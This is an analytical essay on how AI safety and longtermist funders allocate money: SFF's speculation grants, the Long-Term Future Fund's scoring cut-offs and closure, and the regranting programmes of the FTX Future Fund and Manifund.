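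The settlement moves budget according to the recommenders' opinion. This would be fine if they knew much more than the speculators, but a speculator who has known an applicant for years may well be the better judge of that applicant. Recommenders can compare many projects and argue about them, but they have little time for each. SFF asks them for about 30 hours of work, according to Mowshowitz, and in 2026 they had more than 200 applications that had already passed the speculators, which leaves under nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more than the 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt "starved for time".

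The settlement also doesn't account for urgency. Suppose Alice can fund one of two organisations that recommenders will value equally. One will close in June without the money, and the other has a year of reserves. Both grants return the same amount to her budget, although only the first keeps an organisation open. Her safest choice is an organisation so well regarded that the round is certain to fund it, but an early grant makes the least difference there. The formula doesn't reward her for choosing the urgent case, though a conscientious speculator would do so anyway.

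Small speculation grants earn speculators more new budget per dollar than large ones. SFF values a speculation grant as the first money the organisation receives, and the first dollars are the most valuable. Suppose the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $400,000. The average dollar of a $20,000 grant is then worth 97.5% of the first dollar, compared with 50% for a $400,000 grant. Twenty $20,000 grants to equally good organisations would therefore return almost twice as much budget as one $400,000 grant. This encourages speculators to spread their money, which limits the damage from any one mistake, but it also discourages them from giving one project everything it needs.

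A speculator loses no more on a harmful grant than on a useless one. The published formula doesn't include negative values, so the most Alice can lose is her $50,000. Suppose she thinks a project has a 50% chance of being judged the best in the round and a 50% chance of being judged dangerous. With the multiplier of 3 from SFF's example, she would get back either $150,000 or nothing, an average of $75,000 on a $50,000 grant. Because first-dollar values are capped, she would lose money on average by funding longer shots. At the same multiplier, a project with a one-in-ten chance of being judged the best would return an average of only $15,000.

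One of SFF's two safeguards against bad incentives is recusal. Many speculators also serve as recommenders, and when SFF settles a speculator's grant, it removes that person's own scores. Five of the nine recommenders who let SFF publish their names in 2025 were on that February's list of speculators. But recusal doesn't stop Alice from arguing for the Beta Institute in the recommenders' meetings, or two speculators on the panel from rating each other's grants generously. There is no sign that anyone has done so.

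The other safeguard is that speculators may fund projects they expect the recommenders to dislike, and they seem to do so. In 2024 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had already received $260,000 in speculation grants when the round recommended $53,000. In 2025 it had again received far more than the round recommended, $235,000 against $85,000, so speculators evidently didn't treat the first recommendation as final. But a speculator who keeps disagreeing with the recommenders will run out of budget unless Tallinn tops it up. Over time the money moves towards people who think like the recommenders, whether or not the recommenders are right.

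### The ticket into a round

A speculation grant also guarantees an application a place in the round. Without one, an application gets in only if a recommender adds it to the list, which SFF calls whitelisting and says is rare. Recommenders must at least skim every application that has a speculation grant, and may ignore the rest.

A commenter on Habryka's announcement of Lightcone Commons pointed to whitelisting as evidence that SFF doesn't strictly require a speculation grant. Habryka was glad that the exception existed but "wouldn't currently feel comfortable" telling applicants that a speculation grant was meaningfully optional. His caution is surely right for applicants who don't know any recommenders.

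SFF's figure that over 95% of evaluated applications had a speculation grant covers only applications that reached the recommenders. Nearly all of them got there through a speculation grant, and recommenders whitelisted the rest. If 1,000 organisations apply, speculators approve 200 and recommenders whitelist eight more, then 200 of the 208 evaluated applications, or 96%, have a speculation grant, although speculators approved only 20% of applicants. With 250 applicants and the same numbers approved and whitelisted, the figure would still be 96%, but the approval rate would be 80%. The 95% figure therefore shows that whitelisting is rare, but not how hard it is to get a speculation grant or whether speculators choose well.

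Many of the grants are so small that they seem to serve more as entry to the round than as urgent funding. Of the 80 organisations on the 2024 list, 71 had received a speculation grant, and 42 of those grants were for $20,000 or less. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, received $10,000 and was later recommended for $522,000 in the round. It probably didn't need the $10,000 urgently. In 2025 only 20 of the 82 speculation grants on the list were for $20,000 or less, so speculators seem to have begun giving more of the money early.

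The ticket system also gives speculators control over what the recommenders see. In 2024 the fairness group allocated $2.26 million, about $1.87 million of it to organisations with no speculation grant on the list, including university labs at Brown and Berkeley. The speculators had apparently not picked out most of what the fairness recommenders wanted to fund, and those organisations must have come in by another route. A year later almost all of the group's money went to organisations with speculation grants. The speculators may have become more varied by then, as their list now included Irene Solaiman and Bálint Gyevnár, both fairness recommenders in 2025, or applicants may have learned how the system worked.

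Speculators can approve grants on any day of the year, but their incentive to do so depends on the funding rounds. For the main round of 2026, applications closed on 22 April, and speculators had until 6 May to approve grants that would count towards it. SFF settles later grants in the following round, so a speculator who approved one on 7 May would have to wait, perhaps more than a year, to get any budget back. Speculators therefore have the least to gain from helping an organisation whose emergency comes just after the cut-off, and SFF tells applicants that their chances are best while a round is open.

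### Venture grants and direct grantors

Lightspeed Grants offered a similar fast track in 2023, called venture grants. Applicants could ask for a response within 14 days instead of 60 if they explained why it was urgent. Lightspeed had no fast grantors of its own yet, so it let SFF's speculators use their existing budgets and planned to adjust those budgets based on its evaluation of the grants. Unlike SFF, it accepted individuals and arranged fiscal sponsors for them.

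Running two programmes side by side made it harder to avoid paying twice. Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for the alignment research group Orthogonal, $438,000 of it in a first instalment. Orthogonal also received a $275,000 speculation grant. SFF and Lightspeed counted that grant against the second instalment but not the first, so the group was due $713,000 in all. Under SFF's usual rule it would have received $493,000.

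Lightspeed never held a second round. Habryka later estimated that the first took about eight months of staff time, plus $20,000 for each of five evaluators. He wanted roughly $500,000 a year to run it again.

Lightcone Commons also has early grants, but a project doesn't need one to enter the round. A funder who gives a direct grantor a budget chooses how grants are checked before they are paid: by a personal review, by a checklist that Lightcone's staff go through, or not at all. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. As at SFF, the project keeps the early grant even if the round allocates it less.

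The incentives for the grantor are different, because direct grantors don't have to share a fixed pot. By default, they get back what they gave if the round funds the project, but no more than that, however highly the evaluators rate it. A grantor who backs projects with an 80% chance of being funded in full will lose a fifth of the budget each round on average. Grantors can avoid losses only by backing projects that are almost certain to be funded, most of which would have received the money anyway. Habryka encourages funders to correct for this by raising the budgets of people who made excellent grants and partly repaying those whose projects narrowly missed funding. How much risk direct grantors take will depend on whether funders do this.

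More frequent rounds could matter more than the repayment rule. A speculator with $100,000 can make $100,000 of early grants before having to wait for a round to settle. With one round a year, that is the limit for the year, but with a round every three months and full repayment each time, the same budget could support $400,000 a year. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying, but expected few direct grants in the first round. Lightcone Commons has since decided the grants for that round.

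## The Long-Term Future Fund from 2017 to its closure in 2026

From 2021, anyone could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) on any day instead of waiting for a funding round. A few part-time managers scored each application to decide whether to fund it. Unlike SFF, whose procedure has no passing score, the LTFF published the score a grant needed, so outsiders can track that threshold as the fund's available money rose and fell.

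### From established organisations to individuals

Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy ran the fund at first and gave mainly to established organisations. In late 2018 a team of five took over, with Matt Fallshaw as chair and Toner and Habryka among the members. The new team began making many small, speculative grants to individuals, which few other funders did at the time.

By 2020 the fund held three rounds a year, each with about 50 applications and about $450,000 to give, according to Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with year-round applications. She thought this greatly increased the fund's impact, because it brought in projects that funders with fixed rounds or narrower interests never saw. She also stopped requiring grantees to accept a public report. She thought this attracted better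 applications too, but 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it didn't report publicly.

Monthly applications rose from 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023, according to the fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The next payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), covers the following eleven months. The table also includes Manifund's count for 2025 and the lifetime total from EA Funds. Some of the periods overlap.

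| Period | Paid out | Grants | Share of applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $1.3M | 34 | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | about $9.1M | 263 | 30% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16M | 327 | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.36M | 141 | 19% |
| 2025 | $1.2M | 20 | unknown |
| 2017 to August 2026 | just under $35M | more than 820 | unknown |

The fund itself calculated the 37% and 19% figures. The other two percentages are the number of grants divided by the number of applications received, which gives a lower figure when many applications are still awaiting a decision.

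The fund paid out about half of its lifetime total in the 27 months from January 2022 to March 2024. Nearly all the growth came from making more grants, since the average grant was about $38,000 in 2020 and $35,000 at the peak. Applications quadrupled over the same period, yet a larger share succeeded, so either the applicants had improved or the managers had lowered their standards.

*LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) puts the total for 2022 alone at $12 million. (Linch and calebp are the forum names of two of the managers, Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh.) But the payout report gives almost the same sum for a period four months longer, and the fund was spending about $1 million a month by March 2023, so the true figure for 2022 was probably nearer $10 million.

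### How the managers decided

Most managers did other work in the field and gave the fund three to ten hours a week. Habryka ran the discussion site LessWrong, for example, and Lauro Langosco was a doctoral student in AI safety at Cambridge. EA Funds wanted grants judged by people who did similar work. In 2023 it had only one full-time employee, Parikh.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, August 2023) describes how the fund voted on applications. One manager, the principal investigator, assessed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could also score it. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above the cut-off.

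In principle, a score of zero meant that a grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score meant that the project would do harm, but managers didn't all vote that way. One usually gave a low positive score to a project that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote it. Another gave such projects a negative score but offered to change it if others felt strongly.

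If three managers score a project 5, 2 and 1.5, the average is 2.83, so the project passes at a cut-off of 2.5 and fails at 2.9. A project scored 5, 5 and −3 averages 2.33. It passes at 2.0, the cut-off for most of 2022, even though one manager thinks it harmful, but it fails at 2.5. Under SFF's rule, the first manager could have funded either project without the others. At the LTFF, a colleague's objection lowered the average, and it was more likely to stop a grant when the cut-off was high.

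When managers disagreed about a grant, the fund tended to side with its strongest supporter. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a charity that maintains websites for people new to AI safety, received $99,330 although two of the managers who examined the grant closely doubted that it met the bar. Some worried that the charity was working on too many projects and that its sites might give newcomers a worse impression of the field. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant, and it passed on a vote. Zhang explained that the fund generally leaned towards funding a grant if one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because a grant that everyone mildly likes is less likely to be a great success.

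Most applications didn't get that much discussion. By 2023 usually only one manager looked at an application, and Bergal gave it a second look. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The LTFF then worked much like a group of regrantors whose decisions got a light check, and Bergal mentioned formally turning it into one. She didn't push for the change, and guessed that regrantors would miss some good projects that came in through the application form.

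A former manager, commenting on Bergal's post, thought the shortage of time had affected who got funded. Managers relied on their own networks and other people's impressions, so applicants they already knew had a much better chance. Managers also found it hard to evaluate new organisations with large budgets, and funded individuals instead. This somewhat weakens the case for open applications, because strangers could apply at any time but were less likely to succeed.

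### How the cut-off followed the money

For most of 2022 the fund had a cut-off of 2.0, and even then too few applications passed for it to spend $7.5 million in six months. After FTX collapsed that November, the whole field had much less money, and the managers raised the cut-off to 2.5.

On 3 July 2023 the fund was short of money, with $993,000 in reserve, about a month's spending. The managers put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the grants above the bar, and by August the cut-off score was 2.9.

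Open Philanthropy supplied between 40% and 45% of the fund's money in 2022. In August 2023 it stopped giving a fixed amount and offered instead to give $2 for every $1 from other donors for six months, up to $3.5 million. EA Funds wanted the fund to be more independent. Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy while chairing the LTFF, and her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, was on the board of the fund's host charity.

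By mid-September donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which the match raised to $3.3 million, and they later filled the match completely. Zabel wrote that the matching money would probably have paid for other grants in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio, which covers similar causes. Up to two-thirds of the $5.25 million that the full match produced was therefore probably not new money for the field.

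| Date | Cut-off | Money available to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | More than enough for the applications that passed |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | Roughly $5M per six months |
| August 2023 | 2.9 | About $1M in reserves and firm promises |
| Around September 2023 | Highest point; no figure published | Donations and matching money beginning to arrive |
| June 2024 | Back to about the early 2023 level, so roughly 2.5 | Match filled |

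Bergal and colleagues estimated that if the first increase in the funding bar had applied from the start of 2022, the fund would have turned down 28% of the grants it made that year before the increase. Because the estimate uses the managers' own scores, it is strong evidence that plentiful money had let weaker projects through. If the scores are right, these projects were a substantial minority of what the fund paid for in its richest year.

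The scores are a rough measure, though. Managers mostly tried to judge how likely an application was to pass the funding threshold, and scored carefully only near it. They may have adjusted their scoring when the threshold moved, and the team changed often. The scale also doesn't measure how much more good a project scored 2.9 does per dollar than one scored 2.0.

The fund's policy on saving made these swings larger. The fund evened out its spending over months but generally not over years, so its bar for grants fell after a windfall and rose during a shortage. Zhang and Parikh argued that the managers had no special knowledge of when money would be scarce, that they couldn't invest it as well as large donors could, and that donors had complained about money sitting unspent. These arguments are reasonable, but if the fund had saved the money it spent on its weakest grants of 2022, it could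 have paid for better ones in the summer of 2023.

In February 2022 the fund gave $200,000 to the founders of the forecasting site Manifold Markets. Zhang, who had recommended the grant, was still broadly glad of it in June 2023, but noted that $200,000 had become "arguably much more costly" because much less money was available.

At the height of the shortage, Habryka ranked the next $1.3 million of grants among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many were for people who had just finished the MATS training programme and urgently needed money to continue their research. He was writing in a fundraising appeal, but he also said there that he was unsure about the value of anything beyond about $2 million. An extra dollar in 2023 therefore probably paid for good work that would otherwise have waited or gone unfunded, whereas a year earlier it would mostly have gone to weaker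 applications.

### Grants on either side of the line

To show donors what their money would fund, Parikh ranked six months of applications by average score and added up the costs from the top down. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each budget level, and Zhang combined and altered them to make fictional examples. Each row below lists grants that the fund would probably make with that row's budget for six months, but not with the budget in the row above.

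| Six-month budget | Examples of what the fund would add | Corresponding cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Four months for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000); a year for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study how advanced models fail ($55,000) | Well above 2.9 |
| $1M | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting language models ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) | Above 2.9 |
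| $5M | Nine months for a recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000); a Spanish translation of a series of blog posts ($15,000) | 2.5 |
| $7.5M | A year for a computer science PhD to start on a new research area, after an earlier training grant without substantial results ($85,000); a communications firm to train staff of longtermist organisations ($58,000) | 2.0 |
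| $10M | A trip to present a paper that the managers don't consider particularly impactful ($2,000); a master's degree in conflict and security ($75,000) | Lower than the fund had ever used |

In August 2023, the cut-off fell between the $1 million and $5 million levels. The machine learning PhD would have met the cut-off, but the translation might have needed more donations.

Zhang also described a common borderline applicant. A student or recent graduate of a leading university asks for money to do independent research, and the managers don't find the proposal very compelling. The applicant has shown interest in the field and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought a typical such application would have scored between 2.0 and 2.5, so the fund would have accepted it for most of 2022 and rejected it in early 2023.

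The examples include little information about each applicant, although the managers gave a lot of weight to the person and their fit for the project, so a grant that looks dull on the list may have gone to someone outstanding. The authors were also raising money, which gave them a reason to make the $5 million level look attractive. But they had no such reason to link the unimpressive grants at $7.5 million to the cut-off they had used a year earlier, so that part of the account is especially credible.

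In November 2023 the managers published ten more disguised applications, all of which the fund had narrowly turned down. One was from a software engineer with seven years' experience who wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety. Another asked for $25,000 to study how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. By June 2024 the fund had the money to pay for projects like these and had lowered its bar again, so Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the same list as examples of grants it would narrowly accept.

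In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published a third list, of nine applications just above or below its funding bar, but did not say which were above it. Several of the applicants look stronger than those in the borderline cases of 2023. One, an expert in international law, sought $25,000 to finish a book on governing catastrophic AI risks, and another, a researcher with several publications, sought $60,000 to study deception in language models. The bar may have risen or the applicants may have improved, but the comparison is weak because the later list gives far more detail about people's achievements.

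### The last years

The fund never returned to its 2022 size. Parikh took over from Bergal, and Zhang joined EA Funds full-time. In 2024 the managers became stricter about funding research into the inner workings of AI models, because other funders had begun to pay for it. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was covering EA Funds' running costs but none of its grants.

That year the fund's host charity, Effective Ventures, was closing down, and EA Funds merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The merger stopped the processing of new grants throughout June and July. *EA Funds and CEA are merging* warned that EA Funds wouldn't process applications received after 9 May until August at the earliest. The LTFF's public grants for all of 2025 equalled about five weeks of spending at its spring 2023 rate.

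Lack of money can't fully explain such a low figure. When it closed, the fund still had about $3.7 million, three times what it had given in 2025. Some of that money may have arrived late. But the fund had applications waiting, which suggests that by the end it was short of people to assess and process grants, much as Muehlhauser says Coefficient is.

### Closure and the Transformative AI Fund

In January 2022 there was serious talk of closing the fund, but most of the projects that might have replaced it either never started or did only part of its work. Parikh announced the closure on 11 August 2026 in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and gave three practical reasons.

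Few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, but by 2026 several had large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and training. A typical LTFF grant therefore probably had a smaller counterfactual effect in 2026 than in the fund's early years.

The managers also had other work they thought was more valuable. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons. The fund had always depended on busy people who could spare a few hours a week, and their main jobs had drawn several managers away before.

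The third reason was friction with the host charity, CEA. Parikh wrote that most of the fund's grants were well within what CEA could do, but many of those that excited him most were legally complex or risky for CEA's reputation, including grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and for work close to policy and advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself considering only grants that CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's choice was reasonable but didn't want to work under it. Narrowing the search in this way is a real drawback for a fund meant to support projects that larger funders find awkward, and counts of rejected applications don't capture it.

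Parikh didn't want to give the fund's name to a new team. He argued that the fund's track record reflected the judgment of particular people, and that their successors should build a track record of their own.

The managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining balance for existing applicants and other longtermist projects. With applicants' permission, they shared almost all LTFF applications with Lightcone Commons. The fund tentatively committed $2 million to that platform's first round, which would leave about $800,000 for the managers to grant directly to applicants. Parikh said that spending the money this way meant they didn't have to lower the bar much to finish.

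Habryka was a manager of the LTFF and the head of Lightcone Commons, so the platform waived its fees on the fund's money. A commenter replied that the risk of bias towards friends and former colleagues mattered more than the fees.

The other $900,000 or so seeded the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched on the same day. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It takes applications all year from individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects. Most of its money is for technical AI safety and governance, and it funds biosecurity and nuclear work only where they overlap with AI. It can still make grants to individuals, for-profits and policy work, and CEA is trying to make these grants easier to process.

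Lowe Lundin, who led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time, and Parikh advises it. EA Funds expects much more money to reach the field soon and fears there won't be enough organisations to use it well, so it wants to pay for many early attempts. It expects most of the grants to achieve little or nothing.

EA Funds promised quarterly reports on the new fund, the first before the end of 2026, but doesn't seem to have published one by early December. Giving What We Can accepts donations for the fund on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page but doesn't recommend the fund, because it hasn't evaluated it yet.

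## Giving individuals their own budgets at the Future Fund and Manifund

Asya Bergal considered formally turning the Long-Term Future Fund into a group of regrantors. The FTX Future Fund tried that arrangement in 2022 with far more money. Its staff included Nick Beckstead, who had been the Long-Term Future Fund's first manager, and the philosopher William MacAskill. They funded projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on AI, pandemics and economic growth. They wanted to spend the first year testing new ways to give money away.

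### The 2022 trial

The FTX Future Fund first invited 21 regrantors. It wanted people who would know of good projects that its staff would miss, and it preferred those who didn't already have easy access to money. In early April 2022, the staff expanded the group to more than 100 and set aside over $100 million for the trial. Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, mostly towards the lower end (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*; "leopold" is Leopold Aschenbrenner's forum name). Another 60 or so people had no budget but could suggest grants on a short form, and the staff gave their suggestions some deference.

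A regrantor found a project, talked to the people behind it and sent the staff a recommendation. The staff checked it mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, and approved it unless they found a problem. They usually answered within 72 hours and then arranged the payment. They were less willing to approve money for organisations that similar funders already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things.

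One regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full-time. The staff approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach chose biosecurity over an offer from a law firm.

The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good their grants seemed. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund's staff later gave money to a project the regrantor had supported first. Regrantors who spent a whole budget well could get another, and unspent budgets expired after about six months. Payment by volume and an expiry date both encourage people to spend even if they haven't found anything good. The bonus for later funding gives them a reason to be selective, though like SFF's impact futures it rewards people for predicting what the funder will like. Most regrantors don't seem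 to have rushed. By mid-June more than half had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more.

### Regrants, open applications and staff grants

The Future Fund also gave money in two other ways. It held a three-week open call for applications, starting on 28 February, and its staff made some grants themselves. Beckstead and colleagues published figures for all three methods as of mid-June.

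| | Regranting | Open call | Staff's own grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and investments | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31M | $27M | $73M |
| Average | about $185,000 | about $390,000 | about $2.9M |
| Of $500,000 or more | 11, worth $23M | 14, worth $15M | 16, worth $71M |
| Under $50,000 | 110, worth $2M | 6, worth under $1M | 3, worth under $1M |
| For AI | 60, worth $11M | 15, worth $5M | 1, worth $5M |

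Regrantors made 110 of the Future Fund's 119 grants under $50,000, at an average of about $18,000. They also made 60 of its 76 AI grants. These included $37,500 for Thomas Kwa's research on AI safety and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research and study, mostly in AI safety.

About three-quarters of the regranted money, though, went to eleven large grants. One of them, $5 million for the research assistant Elicit, made up a sixth of the total. Others included $2 million to launch a forecasting centre and a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets. An ordinary foundation could make grants of this size, so regrantors were useful here less for saving staff time than for finding the projects.

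The staff were most enthusiastic about regranting. They estimated that it took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. The average regrant was also less than half the size of the average open-call grant, so it must have taken less than a quarter as much staff time. They expected the gap to widen, because much of the time spent on regranting had gone into setting it up.

That estimate covers only the staff's time. A reader asked whether it included regrantors' hours, but nobody answered. Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, pointed out that the open call probably took up much more of applicants' time than regranting did. A proper comparison would include the hours of staff, regrantors and applicants, but the fund published no figures for the last two groups.

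Over 1,700 people and organisations applied to the open call, and the fund accepted 4% of them. A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. About a fifth scored 6 or more, and that fifth included roughly 60 of the 69 successful applications. The staff could quickly reject most of the rest and accept the best, so they spent much of their time arguing about borderline cases. The open call took about twice as long as they had hoped. They thought their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour, and they had no plans to run another open call in the next few months.

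They had also hoped that technology founders from outside their usual circles would propose new projects, but most of the applications they liked came from people already working in these areas. A commenter replied that three weeks was too short for someone with a full-time job and no contacts in the field to hear about the call and develop a plan. If so, the call is weak evidence against open applications in general. The Long-Term Future Fund, which took applications all year, had a better experience with them.

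The staff thought the regrants were about as good as their other grants. They said that they wouldn't have known about most of these opportunities otherwise, and that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring to the regrantor. This suggests that regrantors found good projects for the fund and rarely persuaded it to make poor grants, but the 80% mostly reflects the staff's view of the eleven largest grants. The 110 smallest grants were only about 6% of the money, so the staff could have had doubts about all of them and still reported the same figure. The staff also already knew of at least one of the eleven largest recipients, Manifold Markets, because it had applied to the open call as well.

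### The missing review and the collapse of FTX

Beckstead and colleagues planned to continue the trial until the autumn and then systematically review the quality of the grants. They had partly randomised who received a budget and who could only suggest grants, which, perhaps unintentionally, prepared for this review. Suppose 200 suitable people had been divided at random, with half receiving budgets and half receiving only the form for suggesting grants. If the first group's grants had turned out better, the likely reason would be the budgets rather than differences between the people.

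Parker Whitfill, a commenter, suggested two more tests. The fund could compare applications that scored just above its cut-off with those just below, since the two groups would have been almost equally good. It could also approve some borderline grants at random. Either test would need someone to check a few years later how both the successful and the rejected applicants had done. No other funder of this kind has had as good a chance to measure its counterfactual effect.

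FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the review doesn't seem to have appeared. The June update doesn't give separate results for people with and without budgets, so outsiders learned nothing from the randomisation. That leaves only the staff's own impression of the programme after less than four months, and they had said it was too early to tell whether the new projects would go well.

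The fund's staff had resigned the day before the bankruptcy, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Anyone who had left a job because of such a promise was worse off than if the fund had never made it. FTX's bankruptcy estate could also try to recover money the fund had already paid. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled with the estate in 2023 for about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. There seems to be no public list of which regrants the fund paid, cancelled or took back, so the $31 million is the value of the grants made by June, and recipients may have kept less.

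The total for the whole trial is also unclear. Manifund wrote in 2023 that the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million through the trial, close to the amount originally set aside, but the true total was probably lower. To reach $100 million, regrantors would have had to give about $20 million a month from mid-June to the end of September. Before then, they had given only about $12 million a month, even assuming they made all those grants after the expansion in April.

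### How Manifund makes a regrant

Manifund has close ties to the Future Fund. Austin Chen co-founded it as the charitable arm of the forecasting site Manifold Markets, whose first investment round had begun with an offer from a Future Fund regrantor. The Future Fund also gave Manifund $500,000 for an earlier programme that let Manifold users donate their winnings. In May 2023 Chen and his colleague Rachel Weinberg were introduced to an anonymous donor, "D", who had liked the Future Fund's regranting programme and wanted to fund something similar.

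In the summer of 2026 Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had run FTX's sister trading firm and served a prison sentence for her part in the fraud. She started a work trial in July, went full-time in August and used the name "Carol" until September, when *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced her appointment. The announcement also says that the Future Fund's approach directly inspired much of Manifund's work.

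Manifund set out its procedure at the launch in July 2023. A donor gives money to Manifund, a registered charity, and divides it among regrantors, who never hold it themselves. A regrantor usually starts by talking to someone with a project, then decides on an amount and writes a public explanation. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and within the charity's mission. They then credit the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it.

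In October 2023, Joel Becker made one of the smaller grants, to Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness. Long had ideas for experiments but wasn't sure whether to ask an AI company for a desk, access to its models and almost none of its engineers' time. According to Manifund, Becker found it "preposterous" that someone so well placed was hesitating over so little. He used his budget to pay $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, when Long would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Becker needed no committee's agreement, and after Manifund's check Long could withdraw the money without finding a charity to receive it for him. Few foundations would consider a grant of $7,200, and the case for this one depended on Becker knowing what Long was hesitating about.

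Manifund's published check is narrower than the Future Fund's. It doesn't mention effects on the wider community, and it lists legality and mission, while the Future Fund's staff looked first for possible harm. Manifund relies more on outside scrutiny, because anyone can see who made each grant, who received it, how much it was for and why.

The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names secret. When a reader asked for a list in 2022, Jeff Kaufman guessed that applicants would overwhelm any regrantors it named. Ryan Carey worried that a public list would help someone with a harmful project find the one regrantor willing to fund it. A third commenter said that a public grantmaker could never be sure whether new acquaintances were only after money, but admitted that secrecy also had risks, including favouritism.

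A dispute in 2023 shows how publicity can help guard against favouritism. An anonymous reader objected that Weinberg, who was young and had no record as a grantmaker, had received a $50,000 budget while in a relationship with Chen. The two had married the month before. Chen replied under Manifund's launch post that they both had budgets so they could test their own website. Some commenters thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for that. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that nobody else would have hired her to make grants, but said that using the site had already led her to fix many small problems with it. Outsiders could not have raised the same objection about the Future Fund because they did not know who its regrantors were.

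Publicity also makes Manifund unsuitable for some grants. One of its first grants partly covered a researcher's medical expenses, and a commenter thought such information should be private. Another commenter noted that people with unusual names give up more privacy by applying, because anyone can find them with a search. Manifund tells people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders. It would have been a poor fit for most of the grants that the Long-Term Future Fund didn't report publicly.

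### The first year's budgets

D chose the five regrantors with the largest budgets, up to about $400,000 each, and funded their budgets. Manifund chose eleven others, with about $50,000 each, and funded their budgets mostly with a grant from SFF. Within a week of the launch, 15 people had applied for budgets and Manifund had accepted two (Austin, 2023, *what we're funding (week 1)*).

The budgets added up to more than the money available. Five budgets of $400,000 come to $2 million, but the pool for the large regrantors held only $1.4 million. The eleven smaller budgets came to about $550,000, and their pool held $400,000. This works as long as some regrantors don't spend everything, and for most of the year they didn't. D had picked well-known people with good judgment, and Manifund found them too busy to look for projects. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was the exception.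 He made nine grants and received a larger budget as a result.

By early September Manifund had committed only about $0.8 million of the $2.4 million it had raised for all its programmes, according to Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023). Regrantors gave about $1.9 million that year, so more than half of it must have come in the last four months. Three of the large regrantors recommended a burst of grants in the final weeks before their budgets expired. The pool ran out, and Manifund had to reject two grants it would otherwise have approved.

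Manifund admitted that something had gone wrong, since the best projects are unlikely to have all appeared in December. Either regrantors had passed over better projects earlier, or they had made good ones wait. In the second case, regranting caused the delay it was meant to remove. Regrantors also lower their bar as a budget's expiry date approaches, because they can't spend what is left afterwards.

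Aschenbrenner, by then a Manifund regrantor, gave $400,000, a fifth of the year's total, for computing and other costs of safety research that Ethan Perez was supervising. Perez had told him that a shortage of computing was delaying the projects. Aschenbrenner gave half at once and the other half two months later, after seeing some progress.

At a review in September, D thought the grants were somewhat better than expected. Manifund rated the small regrantors slightly higher than the large ones, 8 out of 10 against 7. It had chosen several people with little or no grantmaking experience, and they made more grants and talked to each other more, though some withdrew or did nothing. Manifund was rating its own programme, before most of the projects had produced anything.

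Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund did not pay its regrantors. Chen said he had gone back and forth on this and suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives. But without pay or a large budget, busy people had little reason to spend time on regranting.

### From 2024 to 2026

Manifund hoped to expand quickly, and in its 2023 application it asked Open Philanthropy for $5 million and aimed for a budget of $10 million the following year. Open Philanthropy rejected the application. Few individual donors added money to regrantors' budgets either, because they preferred to pick projects themselves. Manifund called fundraising the main limit on the programme.

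| Year | Regrantors | Usual budget | Money available | Regranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 16 | $50,000, or up to $400,000 for five | $1.8M | about $1.9M |
| 2024 | unclear | unclear | unclear | about $1.2M, by subtraction |
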